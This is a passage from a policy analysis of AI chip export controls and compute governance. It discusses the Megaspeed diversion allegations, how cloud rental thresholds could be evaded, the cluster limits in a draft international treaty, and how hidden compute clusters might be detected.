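BIS has a stronger case where the tenant acted like an owner. If a Chinese company chose the hardware, paid for it in advance, took the whole building and sent its own engineers to run it, the cloud company was the owner in little more than name. Many of the largest deals may have been roughly like this, and the opinions did not address them.

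The answer determines whether companies with old contracts face only a February deadline or also penalties for what they have already done. A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because the Export Control Reform Act prevents most lawsuits against BIS rules. A company could still raise the argument in its defense if BIS tried to fine it.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that an executive, Alice Huang, helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to Rogelberg, Megaspeed is suspected of funneling at least $7.5 billion of chips.

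These reports mix two accusations that the law treated differently at the time. Moving servers from Malaysia to China without a license was illegal, but keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese companies was allowed on the usual reading of the rules. A large purchase by a company with Chinese customers is consistent with either.

American prosecutors have an indictment alleging that a chief executive working on Megaspeed's behalf diverted chips, but no court has ruled on the allegation. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. A listing is an official finding, but officials don't have to prove a crime to make one. They need only reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests.

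Rhodium also cites reports that the department had earlier paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS and delayed the listing for months. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of diversion at Megaspeed. Neither the reports nor Nvidia's statement shows where the chips are.

Under the November rule, the distinction between moving the chips and renting them out would matter much less. Megaspeed is not American, so any advanced chip for its sites in Malaysia would need a license because of the location. At the roughly $35,000 per GPU in the EarthMade order, $7.5 billion would buy about 214,000 chips. If they were H100s, renting 0.4% of them to a Chinese company would exceed the threshold in section 744.24. The Entity List now adds a separate barrier. These measures don't remove chips already in place, but they make spare parts and replacements harder to get.

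### Finding out who the customer is

A cloud company knows its customers better than a computer shop does because it has a contract, regular payments and a record of every login. It can also cut off a customer within minutes, whereas nobody can recall a smuggled chip. Some people who want to keep selling to China see this as a reason to allow supervised rentals.

But much of what the cloud company knows comes from the customer. A Chinese developer can ask an acquaintance in Singapore to register a company, rent chips in its name and connect through a server there. The cloud company then sees a Singaporean company, bank account and internet address. The rule covers computing provided "directly or indirectly", so the arrangement still needs a license if the cloud company knows about it.

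A cloud customer's spending is often the best clue that it is hiding its real owners. A thousand H100s at $2 an hour each cost about $17.5 million a year, a strange expense for a new company with two employees and no product. An operator can ask for audited accounts, the names of the real owners and the source of the funds. Banks do this routinely, and even they often miss a carefully built chain of companies. The operator also has less reason to look hard, since it would lose $17.5 million a year by turning the customer away.

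A customer can also divide a job among several cloud companies. Ten unconnected companies could each rent the customer 700 H100s without passing the threshold. If those 7,000 chips worked as efficiently as an ordinary cluster, they could do the computation needed to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model in a little over five months. They would be slower in practice, but the Covenant-72B project has trained a smaller model over the internet in much the same way.

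BIS could argue that the ten sites had become linked data centers while the job ran. But each operator would see only its own 700 chips and would have no way of knowing about the other nine sites. Operators would need to share customer records to detect the pattern, and they are competitors with good reasons to keep those records private. Inference is even easier to divide because each site can answer its own users without contacting the others.

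### How companies, analysts and China have responded

The industry's first reaction went further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips will no longer supply neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, if any of their capacity goes to Chinese firms. The rule would let each data center keep serving Chinese customers up to 12 million TPP. A seller has little reason to use that allowance, since it cannot count the chips behind each customer and could be penalized if the total is over the limit.

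Nvidia also told its partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put related loans on hold, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of reporting by SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule. Some of that business may return once BIS starts to grant licenses.

Rhodium Group modeled two policy scenarios and compared them by the ratio of computing power in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. In the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers, and the ratio falls from a peak of 7 in 2027 to between 3 and 5 by 2030. In the second, it strictly enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027, and by 2030 it ranges from 5 to 17, depending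 on how many chips China can make itself.

The second scenario combines several policies, so it does not show how much section 744.24 would achieve alone. The two scenarios also give the same ratio in 2030, 5, if Chinese chip production does badly in the first and well in the second. Rhodium thinks a muddled outcome between the two is most likely, partly because the US government fears Chinese retaliation. The Commerce Department released the rule days before President Trump was due to meet President Xi in Shenzhen.

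Rhodium expects Beijing to continue its drive for self-reliance in any case, but Chinese companies are still looking for computing capacity abroad. SemiAnalysis expects the largest Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centers between 2026 and 2029, and thinks Chinese developers may move training home and use foreign sites for inference. They could do this under the new rule by spreading inference over many sites that each stay below the threshold.

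## Defining clusters instead of chips

A gamer usually owns one graphics card, while a company that trains a large model needs thousands. A rule could therefore regulate only quantities of chips that no household would own. The November 2026 control on remote access partly does this, since it applies only above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. With such a rule, regulators don't have to decide whether an RTX 5090 is a gaming product, but they do have to specify how to add up different chips and which ones count as part of the same cluster.

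### Quantity limits in US law

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaFLOPS (100,000 teraFLOPS) at 64 bits, or 200 petaFLOPS at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 400 racks side by side would fill that space, which may include empty floor between racks. Exporters need a license to send many kinds of chips to such a system in China, including chips in 3A991, the lightly controlled entry that covers most gaming cards. A shop in Shenzhen can import RTX 5080s freely, but an exporter who knows that about 3,600 of them will go into one supercomputer needs a license.

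About 1,500 H100s or 1,900 RTX 5090s reach the limit. The limit is measured in 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which AI developers use much less than scientists do. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is so slow at 64-bit arithmetic that a buyer could install roughly 2,500 before reaching the limit, although each has almost four times the TPP of an H100. The volume test is also easy to get around, because an operator who puts half the machines in a building across the street arguably has two smaller systems.

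The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 counted deliveries instead. Under one license exception, a buyer in most countries could receive chips totaling 26.9 million TPP each calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger orders generally counted toward a national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, unless the buyer had an approved status. Some close allies had no national limit. Because the smaller allowance reset every January, a buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in December and 1,700 more a few weeks later, then put them all in one cluster.

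BIS never enforced these quotas, so nobody learned how well they would have worked. It did not formally rescind them until November 2026, and according to Pillsbury, companies made their own risk-based decisions about compliance in the meantime.

### The covered chip cluster

The most detailed international version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². To make secret runs difficult, governments would have to find and monitor every "covered chip cluster".

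A set of AI chips is a covered cluster if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of either computing rate or memory. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 teraFLOPS at FP16, or a TPP of 15,824. The limits are therefore a TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 GB of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total.
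- Someone has networked them to work together.

Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building count as a covered cluster, apparently even if no cable joins them.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to move its covered clusters into declared facilities and register them. The register would list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had certified its destruction.

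The draft does not exempt consumer hardware. Its definition of an AI chip can include hardware that was designed for something else but works well for AI, such as gaming cards. Ordinary owners stay under the limit only because they have so little of this hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody would cross the limit by accident with a few old game consoles. Smaller sets could stay where they are, but governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Measured by TPP, a single purchase of three RTX 5090s would exceed that threshold.

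Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set much higher thresholds. They would start licensing at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at FP16. The proposed thresholds for regulating clusters therefore differ by a factor of more than 60.

### Sixteen H100s in gaming cards

By TPP, which ignores the bit length of running totals, roughly 38 RTX 5090s exceed the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. With 32-bit totals, the basis for the H100's 989 teraFLOPS figure, it takes roughly 76. The draft joins its two definitions with "or" and doesn't specify which applies when they disagree. The 32-bit figure is fairer for training, which the treaty is mainly meant to limit, but exporters already calculate TPP.

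Memory also complicates the conversion. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, pointed out that a limit on computing rate alone would allow a site with 50 of Nvidia's older A100s. Together, those chips have 4,000 GB of memory, over three times as much as 16 H100s, so they can train a much larger model. Rahman recommended adding a memory limit, and the current draft has one.

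If the GDDR memory in gaming cards counts, 41 ordinary RTX 5090s exceed the 1,280 GB limit, and the choice between 38 and 76 hardly matters. Fourteen cards with 96 GB each would also exceed it. Three of Apple's 512 GB Mac Studios would too, unless the treaty excluded memory that a graphics processor shares with the central processor. A keen hobbyist could own three Mac Studios and fit them on a desk. However, Rahman proposed the limit for HBM and expected film companies' rendering machines, which use GDDR, to stay well below it. The draft's term, "accelerator memory", includes both HBM and GDDR on a plain reading.

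American officials had similar difficulties when they replaced their performance formula for whole computers in 2006. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), they considered counting processors or adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula, but found that these alternatives either raised problems of definition or required more of manufacturers' private data.

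### A café, a laboratory, a studio and a rack

The table applies the draft's limits to some invented but plausible owners, counting GDDR as accelerator memory.

| Machines in one building | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents with 32-bit totals | Memory | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming café, 60 PCs with RTX 5070s | 7.5 | 3.7 | 720 GB | No |
| Gaming café, 100 PCs with RTX 5080s | 22.8 | 11.4 | 1,600 GB | Yes |
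| University laboratory, 8 H100s and 20 RTX 5090s | 16.5 | 12.2 | 1,280 GB | By TPP only |
| Film studio, 20 workstations with 96 GB cards | About 10 | About 10 | 1,920 GB | By memory only |
| Rack of 40 converted RTX 5090s | 16.9 | 8.5 | 1,280 GB | By TPP only |
| Rack of 16 RTX 5090s rebuilt with 96 GB | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1,536 GB | By memory only |

If the treaty used 32-bit totals and counted only HBM, it would cover none of these owners, not even the two with racks of converted cards. If it used TPP and counted all memory, it would cover every owner except the smaller café. A cluster rule ought to cover the racks, but no combination of these performance measures and memory rules covers both racks without also covering the larger café.

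That café is a covered cluster because its PCs are in the same place. Dropping the location test might not exempt it, since the combined bandwidth of 100 PCs with ordinary one-gigabit connections could exceed 25 gigabits per second. A distributor with 41 unopened RTX 5090s on a shelf has a similar problem.

Scher and colleagues accept that owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely. The film studio and the laboratory could probably manage this, but the café's business is renting out seats at the machines. Exempting cafés would be sensible, but inspectors would then have to decide what a set of graphics cards is for, and a quantity limit was supposed to make that decision unnecessary.

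None of these owners comes near the American limits, which start at well over a thousand gaming cards. Those limits avoid the café problem almost entirely, but they also let a company install a thousand RTX 5090s.

### Why small amounts should stay out

A single card takes a very long time to train a large model. The draft assumes that chips run 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak rate. At that rate, one RTX 5090 would need about a year and a half to reach 10²² operations, the point at which a training run needs approval. Sixteen H100s would reach it in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, where runs are banned.

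Exempting small amounts also makes the rule much cheaper to enforce and protects the privacy of people who pose no danger. This is partly why Sastry, Heim and colleagues wanted to keep consumer computing out of a chip registry.

This argument is weaker for inference, because a home computer can run a model that somebody else trained at great expense. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become far more capable since then. If running a model became dangerous in itself, a limit of 16 H100s would exempt many of the machines that could run one.

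### Finding a cluster

A quantity limit works only if someone can find the clusters above it. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well different methods detect progressively smaller facilities, and concluded that detection becomes much less reliable below about 10,000 H100s.

A facility of that size draws about 10 megawatts and normally has cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which are visible from above. The building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all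 four below that size.

Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. Ten megawatts of steady demand is noticeable, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way. A container drawing 100 kilowatts is much harder to pick out among millions of medium-sized businesses. Sales records can identify the owners of most data center chips but may not show which building the chips are in, and small sites produce fewer documents and have fewer employees who might talk. Inspectors can confirm what is inside a building once they have a reason to go there.

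These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The lower figure is more than 600 times MIRI's limit.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is much more optimistic about detecting small sites. Sixteen H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as roughly 20 American households. They also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power after closing. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a nearly constant load.

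Utilities have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

A careful operator would hide the chips at a larger business, where the site's normal power use would mask theirs. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal 16 H100s. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 of these sites. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them within two years. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and the same chance of finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000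 that the US workplace safety agency carries out.

The two analyses conflict less than they seem to. Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the grid data and will recognize hidden chips when they visit. He also leaves out sites that generate their own power, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider a fairly simple way to hide chips at any scale. Grid monitoring could therefore help a government enforce a limit at home, but it would do much less to reassure the United States and China about each other.

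Neither analysis covers gaming cards. Their power use would make them easier to detect, because they need far more power than H100s for the same training. A site full of RTX 5090s, with similar cooling and server overheads, would reach 10 megawatts with the training capacity of only about 2,600 H100s. But sales records would be much less useful, because the cards could come from hundreds of shops.

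Searching for small electrical loads also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, and a civil liberties group sued. That threshold is a seventh of what 16 H100s draw, and a large family home with an electric car and air conditioning could plausibly reach it in summer.

### Splitting a cluster

An owner can avoid a cluster limit by splitting the hardware among many small sites connected over the internet, as the distributed training projects have done. The usual reply is that splitting is inefficient. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about three times as much over ordinary 100-megabit connections as in one building, and that the memory limit would add roughly 50% to the cost of evasion.

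Whether the higher cost deters a company depends on its alternatives. A company that can legally build one large cluster has little reason to pay three times as much for many small ones. But a company facing a ban has no cheaper legal option, so it would compare the price with the value of the finished model. Rahman estimates that the hardware for such a training run would cost about $31 million without the memory limit, which many technology companies could afford.

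Splitting also requires more people to buy, install and repair hardware at every site, and any of them might report it. Rahman therefore favors rewards for whistleblowers, which impose almost no burden on anyone else. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay people who report violations of chip export rules. Slowing everyone's internet connection enough to stop distributed training would be extremely unpopular, and monitoring traffic would achieve little because the data is usually encrypted and a site may need less than 40 megabits per second. These methods work much better against companies than against a government that is hiding its own project.

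### A limit that has to fall

Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three to offer the same protection.

Gaming cards improve over the same period. If the TPP of Nvidia's top card kept growing by 28% a year, a limit that allowed 37 of today's best cards would allow nine of that year's best a year later and two the year after that. In the third year, a single new card would exceed it.

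Supporters reply that officials can revise the limit. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would let an international agency lower it to make up for better algorithms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes regular reviews by experts, who would lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's test results with less computing. In MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

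Lowering the limit keeps it up to date, but each cut brings in more ordinary owners. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible next step, which is equivalent to 19 RTX 5090s by TPP. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". To avoid this, they propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, which they acknowledge is controversial. If these trends continue, a government that wanted the cluster limit without the research restrictions would have two or three years before it had to choose between leaving dangerous amounts of computing unmonitored and registering gaming PCs.
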